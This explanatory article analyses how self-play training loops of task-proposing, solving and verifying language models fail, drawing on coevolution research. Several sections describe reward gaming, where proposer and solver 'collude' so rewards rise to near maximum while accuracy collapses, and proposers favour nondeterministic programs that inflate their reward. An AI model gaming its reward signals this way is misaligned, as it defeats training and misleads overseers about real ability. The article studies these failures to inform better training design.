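# Failure modes of co-evolving task generators and verifiers in model training

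## How models are trained on tasks and checks they produce

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the check can be as simple as comparing the final answer with the known one, or running the code and looking at the result. But the method needs many tasks, and for a long time people had to write them and supply the answers.

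Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used models to produce training tasks and checks. A model writes the tasks, a model attempts them, and in some systems a model's output also determines which attempts count as correct. The tasks, attempts and checks can all change during training. Researchers hope this will provide an endless supply of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. They also worry that tasks, answers and scores will drift together, so that rewards rise while ability stays flat or falls. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that searches for solutions by imitating natural selection, have worked with coupled learners of this sort since 1990. They have named several ways these learners fail and proposed remedies. Experiments have only begun to show how far those failures and remedies carry over to language models.

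### One round of the loop

The proposer writes tasks (other names for it are challenger, conjecturer and teacher). The gate is the rule that decides whether a task may enter training. The solver attempts the admitted tasks, and the verifier decides which attempts count as correct. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, give an unusually explicit account of how these fit together, for tasks in which the solver must predict the output of a short Python program. In the plainest version of their set-up, a round runs like this:

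1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program on that input and records the output, which becomes the correct answer.
3. The gate admits the task to a training pool if the program ran without error and gave the same output on a second run.
4. The solver takes tasks from the pool, favouring recent ones, and makes 16 separate attempts at each.
5. The verifier compares each attempt with the recorded output and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
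6. The training algorithm updates both roles. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate: the share of the solver's attempts at the task that the verifier accepts. Pu and colleagues estimate it from eight fresh attempts.

The usual algorithm for the last step is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) describes as standard for reasoning models by now. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task:

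advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt's reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the task. A proposer that produces tasks far too easy or far too hard therefore stops the solver from improving, which is why so much effort goes into the proposer's reward. The proposer's update works the same way, with a batch of proposed tasks as the group.

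### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Most later systems build on one of two designs published in 2025. The first, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025), uses a single model as both proposer and solver, switching between the roles by prompt, and uses the Python interpreter as both gate and verifier. Every task comes from a triplet of program, input and output. The solver is given part of the triplet and must supply the output, an input that would produce the given output, or a program that fits a set of examples and a short description. The gate rejects programs that crash, import certain risky packages, or produce different outputs on two runs. To encourage variety, the proposer's prompt includes a few of its past tasks and an instruction to produce something different. The process started from one example, a function that returns its input.

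The proposer's reward is

- 1 − s, if s lies strictly between 0 and 1;
- 0, if s is 0 or 1.

When every attempt succeeds (s = 1), 1 − s is already 0, so the special case only removes the reward for tasks that no attempt solves. The highest reward therefore goes to tasks that the solver gets right only occasionally. Unlike GRPO, which uses one average per task, Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, making six averages in all. As a result, a task that every attempt fails can still change the weights, even though its results don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

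The other design does without the interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started two copies of the same base model, a challenger and a solver, and trained them in turns, holding one fixed while the other learned. For each mathematics question the solver gives ten answers, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Here s is the share of the ten that agree with it, and the challenger earns

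1 − 2|s − ½|, which equals 2 · min(s, 1 − s),

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write it without the factor of 2; GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any such constant, except that it alters how heavily the repetition penalty counts. After its turn the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the gate keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. That filter alone takes 80,000 answers per round. The solver then trains on the surviving questions and earns 1 whenever it matches the majority answer.

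In Absolute Zero, s measures success as checked by the interpreter, whereas in R-Zero it measures agreement among the solver's own answers. If all ten answers make the same mistake, R-Zero's s is 1 and the question looks too easy. If a wrong answer outnumbers the right one, the question may well pass the filter, and training then rewards the solver for repeating the error. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) still builds on R-Zero's design for questions about images, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for the challenger when several variants of the solver disagree on a question.

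Both designs raised benchmark scores, but it is less clear how much of the gain depends on the proposer learning. Zhao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver role, the model still reached 45.4, though the proposer also changed in that run because the roles share weights. In R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to about 49, compared with 45.0 when an untrained challenger wrote the questions. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 53.7, compared with 52.1 with an untrained challenger. So in two of these three comparisons, most of the improvement came from practising on self-made tasks, and the proposer's adaptation added a smaller part. These were short runs, and R-Zero's gains later faded.

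### What decides that an answer is correct

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks verifiers by how far one can trust them. Proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, rank highest. Execution, which means running code or running tests on it, ranks second. It is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are language models that grade answers, rank third. Signals drawn from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, rank lowest. The survey found a loose pattern across the literature in which stronger self-improvement goes with higher-ranked verifiers.

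When a loop trains against a verifier's verdicts thousands of times, it matters both how far a single verdict can be trusted and whether the training can change the verifier. The second depends on the kind of verifier.

- Training cannot alter a proof checker or a Python interpreter. The models do still choose what to feed it: a proposer can state theorems that are true and pointless, or write programs whose output is ambiguous. An outside source of facts has a similar standing, as with the search environment on which *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies for training agents that look things up.
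- Generated tests are a mixed case. In the coder-and-tester systems that Huang and colleagues mention among their forerunners, one model writes a program and another writes the tests that the program must pass. The interpreter is fixed but the tests are a model's work, and a lax tester lets bad code through.
- A learned judge with fixed weights stays the same throughout, yet the solver can drift towards whatever the judge happens to overrate.
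- A majority vote changes with every update to the solver, because the solver casts all the votes.
- A judge that trains alongside the other two roles, as in *J-Zero* (2026), changes by design.

A reward is called grounded if it is computed from something the models cannot change, and intrinsic if it is computed from their own outputs. The majority vote in R-Zero illustrates how an intrinsic reward can become less accurate during training. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of the challenger's questions after each of three rounds and treated the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 79% of the questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions were also getting harder (the score of an early version of the solver, kept fixed, fell from 59% to 47%), so the vote may not have become less accurate on any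 given question. But the challenger had moved the training to questions on which the vote was less reliable.

"Generator" has two meanings in this literature. Pu and colleagues, describing Absolute Zero, use it for the role that writes tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues pair it with "evaluator" and use it for the model that produces answers. A claim that "the generator collapsed" could therefore refer to either, and calling the task writer the "proposer" and the answering model the "solver" avoids the confusion. Chen and colleagues also reserve "verifier" for checks that are guaranteed to be sound and call the rest judges, while many other authors use "verifier" for anything that decides whether an attempt counts.

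### Sorting networks and their parasites

In computing, coevolution is a search that scores each candidate by its encounters with other candidates that are also changing. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports the founding experiment, which was on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. The human record had fallen from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

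Hillis first tried ordinary simulated evolution. He kept a population of 65,536 networks, scored each on a random sample of test sequences, discarded the worse half and bred the rest, splicing networks together and adding random mutations. The best result had 65 steps. The population tended to settle on decent networks that it could not improve without first making them worse. And after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly separated one network from another. (GRPO meets the same trouble when all 16 attempts succeed.)

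He then let the tests evolve as well, as a second population of "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, paired with the network at the same spot on a grid, and scored a point for every test that network failed. Whenever many networks came to share a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and networks with that flaw no longer did well. Runs with parasites kept changing after tens of thousands of generations, while runs with fixed criteria had tended to get stuck after a few hundred. The best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

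As evidence this is fairly thin. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complains that Hillis measured little and that his observations look more intuitive than rigorous. Hillis had also seeded the populations with 32 opening steps that most of the good known networks share, so evolution had only the remaining half or so to find. The set-up proved more durable than the measurements. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe the general form, a population of tests against a population of solutions, along with its known failures, such as disengagement and cycling. It maps onto the training of language models quite directly:

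| Hillis's experiment | Language-model loop |
|---|---|
| Sorting network | Solver |
| Parasite (a set of test sequences) | Tasks from the proposer |
| Check that the output is in order | Verifier |
| Number of tests failed | Proposer's reward, such as 1 − s |
| Number of tests passed | Solver's reward |
| Survival of the better half, splicing, mutation | Reinforcement-learning update |
| (none needed) | Gate |

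The cell is empty because sorting is a convenient problem. Any sequence of numbers is a valid test, and anyone can see whether the output is in order, so Hillis had a perfect gate and a perfect verifier without any extra work. A language model can write a question that has no answer, or one whose answer nothing in the loop can check. Many of the failures in newer systems occur at the gate or the verifier, where the older field has less to offer.

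The analogy with evolution is loose in other respects too. Hillis's networks and parasites had separate gene pools, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer and solver share one set of weights, so an update meant for one role also changes the other. R-Zero uses two models, but they start out identical, presumably with the same blind spots. Evolutionary selection also works on thousands of different candidates at once, so a losing strategy may survive somewhere on the grid. Gradient updates change a single solver little by little, and its earlier versions are lost unless someone saves copies. Remedies that compare or preserve individuals therefore have to be adapted for such a solver.

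Finally, the incentives differ. In competitive coevolution, as Casas describes it, a test scores higher exactly when the individual it tests does worse. Absolute Zero stays close to this. When s is above zero, anything that raises the solver's success lowers the proposer's reward. At s = 0 neither earns a reward, so both benefit if s rises. In R-Zero the rewards for both roles rise together until s reaches ½, and the solver itself produces the official answer. A question with no sensible answer therefore passes the gate if five of the solver's ten guesses happen to coincide. It earns the challenger the full reward, before any repetition penalty, and the solver is rewarded for half of its guesses. By contrast, under Hillis's scoring a parasite could earn points only by exposing a real error in a network.

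## The classic failures of coevolution in a game of numbers

Sorting networks make it hard to study how coevolution fails, because measuring a network's true quality takes work. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, use a much simpler numbers game, in which the candidates are numbers and the larger number wins. An observer can see every candidate's quality at any moment, but the algorithm receives only the results of the contests. Ordinary evolution, which scores each candidate by its own value, solves the game easily. Coevolution can still fail in three ways, all simple enough to work through by hand.

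Cartlidge describes the basic version of the game in *Rules of Engagement* (2004), a doctoral thesis on these failures. Each candidate is a string of 100 bits, and its value is the number of ones, from 0 to 100. Two populations evolve separately. In each generation, every candidate meets a random sample of opponents from the other population, and its score is the share it beats. High scorers leave more offspring, and mutation resets a few bits at random. This process can succeed. Noble reports in the lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* that both of Watson and Pollack's populations reached the maximum value with 25 candidates on each side and 15 opponents for each candidate.

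### Relative and true ability

Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, writes the score as a formula:

score of x = (number of sampled opponents with a smaller value than x) / (number of opponents sampled)

He calls this subjective fitness and the candidate's own value objective fitness. The two match if values lie between 0 and 1, the sample is large and the opponents cover the whole range evenly. A candidate worth 0.7 then beats about 70% of its opponents and scores about 0.7. When Richter drew 100 opponents from an evenly spread population of 400, the scores followed the true values fairly closely. But coevolving opponents descend from recent winners and tend to bunch together. The same candidate scores 0 if its opponents lie between 0.75 and 0.9, and 1 if they lie between 0.1 and 0.6.

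Now suppose both populations climb from 30 to 90 together. Everyone keeps meeting opponents of about their own strength, so the average score stays near one half. The same would happen if both populations sank from 90 to 30. Every win for one side is a loss for the other, and a draw counts as half a win for each, so the two averages add up to 1, apart from sampling noise. A rising average therefore means only that the gap has moved in that side's favour. That side may have improved, or both sides may have got worse while it declined more slowly.

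Cartlidge concludes that a graph of average score over time doesn't indicate quality, and compares it to the pass rate in A-levels, the English and Welsh school-leaving exams. By 2003 the rate had risen for 21 years in a row. Because the exams changed along with the teaching, no one could tell from the pass rate alone whether students were getting better or exams were getting easier. He suggests giving a small group of students a secret exam that stays the same from year to year. Hillis had an even better check for his sorting networks, because he could test the best network of each generation on every possible input.

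The solve rate in a language-model loop is a relative score of this kind. It can stay at 50% whether the proposer and solver are improving together or making no progress.

### Loss of gradient

Suppose one population holds values near 90 and the other holds values near 20. Every member of the first population beats every member of the second, so the first all score 1 and the second all score 0. If mutation turns a 90 into a 70, the 70 still wins every game and leaves as many offspring as before. A 20 that improves to 35 still loses every game, so the improvement spreads only by chance. The algorithm is in effect picking parents at random, and mutation changes both populations without selection to oppose it.

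Where they end up depends on the mutations. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, reset each bit with probability 0.005 per generation, making it a one with probability β and a zero otherwise. Without selection, a string with n ones therefore changes on average by

0.5 × (β − n/100)

per generation. If β is ½ for both populations, the 90s shrink and the 20s grow, each covering half its remaining distance to 50 in about 140 generations. Around 50 they meet again and selection resumes.

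In many real problems, though, one side has the easier job. To imitate this, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge set β to 0.75 for one population and 0.25 for the other. Both climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every member of the favoured population beat every opponent, and selection stopped. The favoured population drifted up to 75 ones and the other fell back to 25, a gap too wide for chance to close. In a run with β at ½ for both, both populations reached 100. The favoured population therefore lost out too, since continued competition might have taken it well past 75.

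With milder asymmetry, the populations can lose contact intermittently. In one of Cartlidge's runs, with β at 0.75 against 0.5 and a higher mutation rate, they lost contact between generations 150 and 175, recovered, and lost it again from 250 to 500. At 0.9 against 0.5, they lost contact within 50 generations and never recovered. Populations can also lose contact without asymmetry. Noble reports that Watson and Pollack's populations did so occasionally when each candidate met one opponent instead of 15. Larger samples and populations make this rarer, but Cartlidge found that some risk remains.

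Selection helps cause the problem. When one side wins almost every time, only encounters with its few members that still lose occasionally can separate better opponents from worse ones. Cartlidge points out that selection removes these members because they score lowest on their side. A proposer that earned 1 − s all the way down to s = 0 would have the same problem, because the tasks that teach the solver nothing would earn the highest reward. Absolute Zero prevents this by making an exception for s = 0.

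The consequences are probably milder for a solver trained with GRPO than for the bit strings. Tasks that the solver always passes or always fails leave it unchanged, because it has no random mutations to make it worse.

### Overspecialisation

The second failure is specialisation, which requires candidates with more than one number. Watson and Pollack gave each candidate ten numbers and decided each encounter by the number on which the two candidates differed most. The best possible candidate scores 10 on every number. According to Noble, the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no true generalist evolved.

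Suppose each player has two numbers, the current opponents are (40,52), (50,49), (70,51) and (80,50), and the candidates are (60,50) and (60,44). The opponents vary widely on the first number and hardly at all on the second, so the first number decides every game these candidates play. Both candidates beat the first two opponents and lose to the last two, even though the second candidate is 6 points worse on the second number. A candidate such as (78,44), which gives up some of the second number for a larger gain on the first, also beats (70,51), so it wins more games than either.

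Once a neglected ability has decayed far enough, it starts to decide encounters again. For example, a candidate at (60,30) loses to (40,52), because the gap of 22 on the second number exceeds the gap of 20 on the first. Selection then favors that ability again, possibly at the expense of another. This would explain why the specialists concentrated on a few numbers *at a time*, and it fits Watson and Pollack's observation that several dimensions can be enough to make a population oscillate.

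Cartlidge uses tennis as an illustration. If one population of players has slow reactions, the other can profit by hitting the ball harder. Power then escalates while accuracy, agility and stamina decline, and the resulting champions are poorly equipped to face an all-rounder. A proposer that has found one weak spot in a solver could start the same process by writing only tasks that target it. However, the tennis example is hypothetical, and the numbers game doesn't show how common this process is in language models.

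### Cycling

The example of the third failure reverses the rule and compares two candidates only on the number where they differ *least*. Three possible candidates are a = (1,6), b = (4,5) and c = (2,4).

| Encounter | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 1 | a wins, 6 to 5 |
| b against c | 2 | 1 | b wins, 5 to 4 |
| c against a | 1 | 2 | c wins, 2 to 1 |

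So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. A mutant a replaces a population of b's, and then a mutant c replaces the a's. Both mutants won by the rules of the game, yet the population has gone from (4,5) to (2,4), which is worse on both numbers. Then b can beat c, and the cycle repeats.

True ability can also fall steadily this way. Under the same rule, (6,3) beats (5,5), (4,4) beats (6,3), (5,2) beats (4,4) and (3,3) beats (5,2). Noble reports that true ability did fall in Watson and Pollack's ten-number experiment with this rule, and stresses that this was not random drift. Selection favored the decline, so relative ability no longer reflected true ability at all.

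But coevolution does not always cycle in a game that contains loops. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals studied the simplest algorithm they could think of, which keeps a single pair of numbers, generates a random mutant nearby, and switches to the mutant if it wins. Mutations are equally likely in every direction. Under the least-difference rule, half of the winning mutants are better on both numbers, and the other half gain a little on one and lose more on the other. On average, a winning mutation still raises each number by about 0.12, if the largest possible mutation has length 1. Funes and Pujals prove that the pair improves at a constant average speed and that its chance of losing to an early ancestor shrinks towards zero.

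Their theorem covers worse cases too. If a game is so evenly balanced that the winning steps cancel out, the pair wanders at random, and larger populations don't help, though such perfect balance is exceptional. They also construct a game in which every mutant beats its parent, but the average winning step leads toward a region where candidates lose. The latest candidate becomes almost certain to lose to its distant ancestors.

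The proof assumes two numbers on an unbounded plane, but Watson and Pollack used ten numbers with a ceiling, and near a ceiling most mutations lower the numbers. Either difference might explain why ability fell in their version. Funes and Pujals also show that inside a bounded region the algorithm never settles on the best point of an intransitive game, even where one exists. Whether the tasks and solvers in language-model training form loops is a separate question, covered with the later evidence on cycling and forgetting.

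### Focusing can be worse than intransitivity

Watson and Pollack introduced intransitivity as one of the central difficulties of coevolution. Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, argue that overspecialisation, which they call focusing, can cause more trouble, even in games without loops.

Their argument starts with a proof that, in a large class of coevolutionary problems, candidates can be represented as points in n-dimensional space and compared by their coordinates, as in the numbers game. Suppose there are three tasks, and write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A solver that passes the first and third tasks is (1,0,1), and one that passes only the first is (1,0,0). The first solver is better because it is at least as good on every coordinate and better on one. A third solver, (0,1,0), is neither better nor worse than the other two, because it passes a task they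 both fail and fails one they both pass. Most real abilities are like this, so the failures that arise in the numbers game because candidates have several dimensions could also arise in these problems.

Bucci and Pollack then tried a simple algorithm intended to remedy both failures in the numbers game. Contrary to expectations, their experiments showed that focusing in transitive games could cause coevolutionary algorithms more trouble than intransitivity did. They advise practitioners to be as wary of focusing as of intransitivity.

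Funes and Pujals describe a focusing game, defined by Bucci, in which a challenger wins if it is larger on *at least one* number. If the challenger is a task and its opponent is a solver, the solver passes only if it matches or exceeds the task on every number. There are no loops in who can pass what, because a solver that passes a task also passes every task that demands less. But a task needs only one large number to win, so the task (95,0) defeats every solver whose first number is below 95. If all the tasks come to look like this, the solvers (80,70) and (80,5) get identical results, and the second ability could disappear without changing any score. Under the least-difference rule, by contrast, either number may decide an encounter, so selection still acts on both to some extent.

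That is a plausible reason for Bucci and Pollack's result, but it depends on how the algorithm chooses opponents. The single-pair algorithm also makes steady progress in the focusing game, gaining about 0.14 on each number per winning step, slightly more than in the intransitive game. With this algorithm, each mutant meets only its own parent, which has roughly the same strengths, and no population of lopsided tasks can build up. Bucci and Pollack claim only that focusing *can* be worse. That is reason enough for someone training a language model to check how wide a range of abilities the tasks cover, even when there is no sign of old strategies returning.

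### What the game leaves out

None of these failures requires a faulty verifier or a malformed task. Like Hillis's sorting problem, the numbers game has a perfect verifier and needs no gate, because comparing two numbers never gives a wrong result and every string of bits is a legitimate opponent. A 20 never gets credit for beating a 90, whereas R-Zero's solver can be rewarded for matching a majority answer that is wrong.

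The two sides in the numbers game also cannot collude, at least under Watson and Pollack's three rules, because whenever one side gains a point, the other loses one. In R-Zero, however, both roles can gain at once.

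## Deciding which generated tasks may enter training

Coupled learners can settle into a state in which both score well and neither improves. Ficici and Pollack described such mediocre stable states in 1998, and Cartlidge illustrates one with a coin-tossing game. One population generates heads or tails and the other predicts the result. The designer hopes for random generators and for predictors that guess each side equally often, which gives every prediction an even chance. But suppose half of the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. Half of them will be wrong on any toss, so a generator scores 50% whatever it does. As long as the generators are unbiased, each predictor scores 50% too. Perfect play would produce the same scores, so selection does not favour better predictors, even though one that always guesses heads would lose most tosses to a generator that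 favours tails.

An algorithm keeps whatever scores well, so mediocre behaviour persists if each side's behaviour gives the other acceptable scores. This is usually called collusion, though it requires no secret agreement. Cartlidge's historical example came close to such an agreement. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers on both sides fired their artillery at the same time each day and spared each other's mealtimes, until their officers rotated the troops and ordered raids. As of 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique developed specifically against collusion.

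Players who collude in a contest with a winner and a loser can do no better than break even, but a teacher and a student who collude can both gain. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, proposed software tutors that would learn while their human students learned from them. If such a tutor earned credit for its students' marks, both would benefit from easy lessons. A proposer and a solver can likewise settle on easy tasks, depending on how the training loop rewards difficulty. They can also settle on tasks whose official answer is wrong or doesn't exist, and a gate that checks tasks before training can keep some of those out.

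### How agreement rewards a shared mistake

Suppose the loop has no answer key and the solver earns its reward by agreeing with itself. In the version that Pu and colleagues used, an attempt whose answer appears k times among n attempts earns k/n. Say that 12 of 16 attempts share the same wrong answer and the other 4 give the correct one. Each wrong attempt earns 0.75 and each correct attempt earns 0.25. The group's average is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.22, so GRPO gives the wrong attempts a positive advantage and the correct ones a negative advantage. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, and later groups might split like this:

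| Wrong / correct attempts | Reward for each wrong attempt | Reward for each correct attempt | Advantage of wrong | Advantage of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 / 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 15 / 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 / 0 | 1 | – | 0 | – |

As the correct answer becomes rarer, each attempt that still gives it receives a larger penalty. Once all 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, the gradient vanishes, so training on this task can no longer move the solver back toward the correct one. By then, the average reward has risen from 0.625 to 1 while accuracy has fallen from 25% to zero.

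With an answer key, the first group would have produced the opposite update, +1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The two updates are exact opposites whenever a group contains only two different answers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of reward size, so the magnitudes depend only on how the attempts split between the two answers. For the same reason, R-Zero's vote, which gives rewards of 1 or 0, produces an equally large update in the wrong direction here.

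Rewarding each attempt by the share of attempts that give the same answer favours the correct answer when it is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and the 12 wrong ones all differ, each correct attempt earns 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06. Agreement can therefore replace an answer key on tasks where wrong answers vary, but not where many attempts make the same mistake. On a task with no definite answer, any answer can earn a high reward if the attempts converge on it.

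### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues tested how much the gate matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, in seven versions of the loop. A single model played both roles. Each run started from a few dozen example tasks and lasted up to 700 steps. Three things varied:

- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earned 1 for matching Python's output, an intrinsic solver the agreement share k/n.
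- **The proposer's reward.** This was always 1 − s. For a grounded proposer, s counted matches with Python's output. For an intrinsic proposer, it counted matches with the answer that the proposer itself had claimed.
- **The gate.** With the gate on, programs had to pass the same two-run check as in Absolute Zero. With the gate off, every proposal that the software could parse entered the pool.

They repeated all seven versions on a small language they designed, to rule out explanations specific to Python. The language was new to the model and has two integer variables and 15 operators for arithmetic, comparison and if-then-else. Every valid expression is deterministic and returns a single integer. For this language, the gate rejects any expression that fails on at least one of 25 trial inputs, for instance by dividing by zero.

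| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
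| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, training helped only with the gate. With the gate, a solver that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one with an answer key, but all four runs without it ended far below where they had started. The gated runs also improved on two other kinds of test, working out a program's input from its output and writing code, while the ungated runs got worse at both.

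For the intrinsic solvers, Pu and colleagues tracked the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy. Without the gate, this difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means that nearly all attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. In that state, a grounded proposer's s is close to 0 and its reward is therefore close to 1, so both roles earn almost the maximum while the solver can no longer do the task. This is collusion observed in a language model, in a more extreme form than the coin-tossing game allows.

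### Why an answer key was not enough

The grounded solvers failed on Python even though the interpreter checked their answers. Pu and colleagues found that without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or circumstance, such as the order in which Python stores a collection, the way it displays decimals, or side effects. For example, a program that puts three words into a set and returns them as a list can produce six different orders, and the order can change from run to run. If all six are equally likely, a solver that understands the program perfectly still matches the recorded output only one time in six.

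The proposer's reward favors programs with random output. A program that returns one of six equally likely values would earn 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, and one that returns a long random number would earn the full 1. The interpreter accurately records the output of a single run, but that output is worthless as an answer key. As such tasks fill the pool, the solver's reward depends less on reading the program correctly.

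No expression in the small language can have two outputs. The grounded solvers did not collapse there, but the intrinsic solvers did, falling from 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18. So a solver trained on agreement can fail even when every valid task has one definite answer, whereas the grounded solvers seem to collapse only when some tasks are ambiguous.

The data don't show that a grounded solver in the small language learns equally well without the gate. The gated runs rose to between 0.60 and 0.63, while the ungated grounded runs stayed near their starting point, at 0.50 and 0.58. Each score comes from 150 test items and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 is too small to be meaningful. Still, Pu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the gate is redundant for these solvers because the language itself guarantees clean tasks.

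The Python gate is also not quite as strict as it looks. A program with two equally likely outputs gives the same output in both trial runs half the time, and so passes. With five trial runs, it would pass only one time in 16. Running a program takes much less compute than sampling 16 answers from a language model, so this is an easy improvement.

### How a grounded proposer made things worse

With an intrinsic solver and no gate, the loop collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded than when it was intrinsic. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's attempts most easily converge on a shared answer, whether or not it is correct.

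This explanation fits poorly with the rest of their results. They say elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on *ambiguous* tasks. Also, the same pairing of grounded proposer and intrinsic solver reached 0.67 with the gate on, even though every admitted task is then fairly clean.

Another possible explanation comes from the reward formula. A grounded proposer gets the highest reward for tasks where the solver is truly wrong, and if the solver's errors coincide, an agreement reward teaches the wrong answer on those tasks. An intrinsic proposer's reward singles out these tasks less reliably because it compares the solver's answers with the proposer's own claims, which may themselves be wrong. But this explanation also fits the gated run poorly, since the proposer there had the same incentive and did no visible harm. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the paradox concerns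 only how quickly two runs reached the same outcome. In practice, though, grounding one role's reward doesn't protect the loop if the other role's reward remains intrinsic.

### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Pu and colleagues let each program that failed the check into the pool with probability ε, the leak rate. They trained a fully intrinsic loop on Python at seven values of ε from 0 (a strict gate) to 1 (no gate).

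The first sign of trouble came at a leak rate of 5%, when the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the held-out test of output prediction barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. The loop therefore failed somewhere between 20% and 40%, well above the rate at which the training signal had started to go wrong.

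A broader average over several kinds of test hid the failure. At a leak rate of 40%, this average was 0.329, slightly above its value before training (0.313). It fell below that starting value only at 70%, by about one point. Pu and colleagues treat this as a later threshold for the broader measure. But training with the strict gate raised the same average to 0.619, so the run at 40% had already lost nearly all of the benefit of training.

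Pu and colleagues tested whether the gate can be relaxed once the solver is competent by training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introducing a 5% leak. The run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but at step 500 it scored 0.481 against the strict run's 0.686. This is odd, because a run with a 5% leak from the start had an accuracy of 0.668, and starting the leak later should hardly be worse. Either resuming from a checkpoint affects the result, or results vary a good deal from run to run. Pu and colleagues don't say how many runs each figure is based on, so the thresholds are best treated as approximate.

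The leak rate also says little by itself about how contaminated the pool is, since that depends on what the proposer writes. If a share v of proposals is valid, the invalid share of admitted tasks is

ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v)).

Suppose a gate lets through 5% of invalid tasks. If half of the proposed tasks are valid, about 5% of the admitted tasks will be invalid. If only one in twenty is valid, almost half of the admitted tasks will be invalid. A gate that worked well early in training can therefore become inadequate only because the proposer has changed.

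A strict gate can leave the solver with too few new tasks. Late in the run with no leakage, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one new task per step, given 8 prompts per step and 16 proposals for each. In a strictly gated run with grounded rewards, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving, more slowly until about step 440 while it practised on stored ones, and then stagnated. Leaking did not help, because the admission rate stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a requirement that tasks match the solver's level and to the proposer's limited capacity for new problems. They recommend occasionally adding tasks from outside.

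### Why noise does less harm on fixed tasks

Studies of unreliable verifiers on ordinary, fixed training tasks have been more encouraging. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when a verifier accepts correct attempts at one rate (the true-positive rate, TPR) and wrong attempts at another (the false-positive rate, FPR). Everything turns on the difference,

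J = TPR − FPR.

Wrong attempts earn FPR on average and correct ones earn FPR + J. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average, the shared FPR drops out and only J remains, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also points out for errors that depend only on whether an attempt is correct. In the simplest version of the model, the probability p of a wrong attempt then changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

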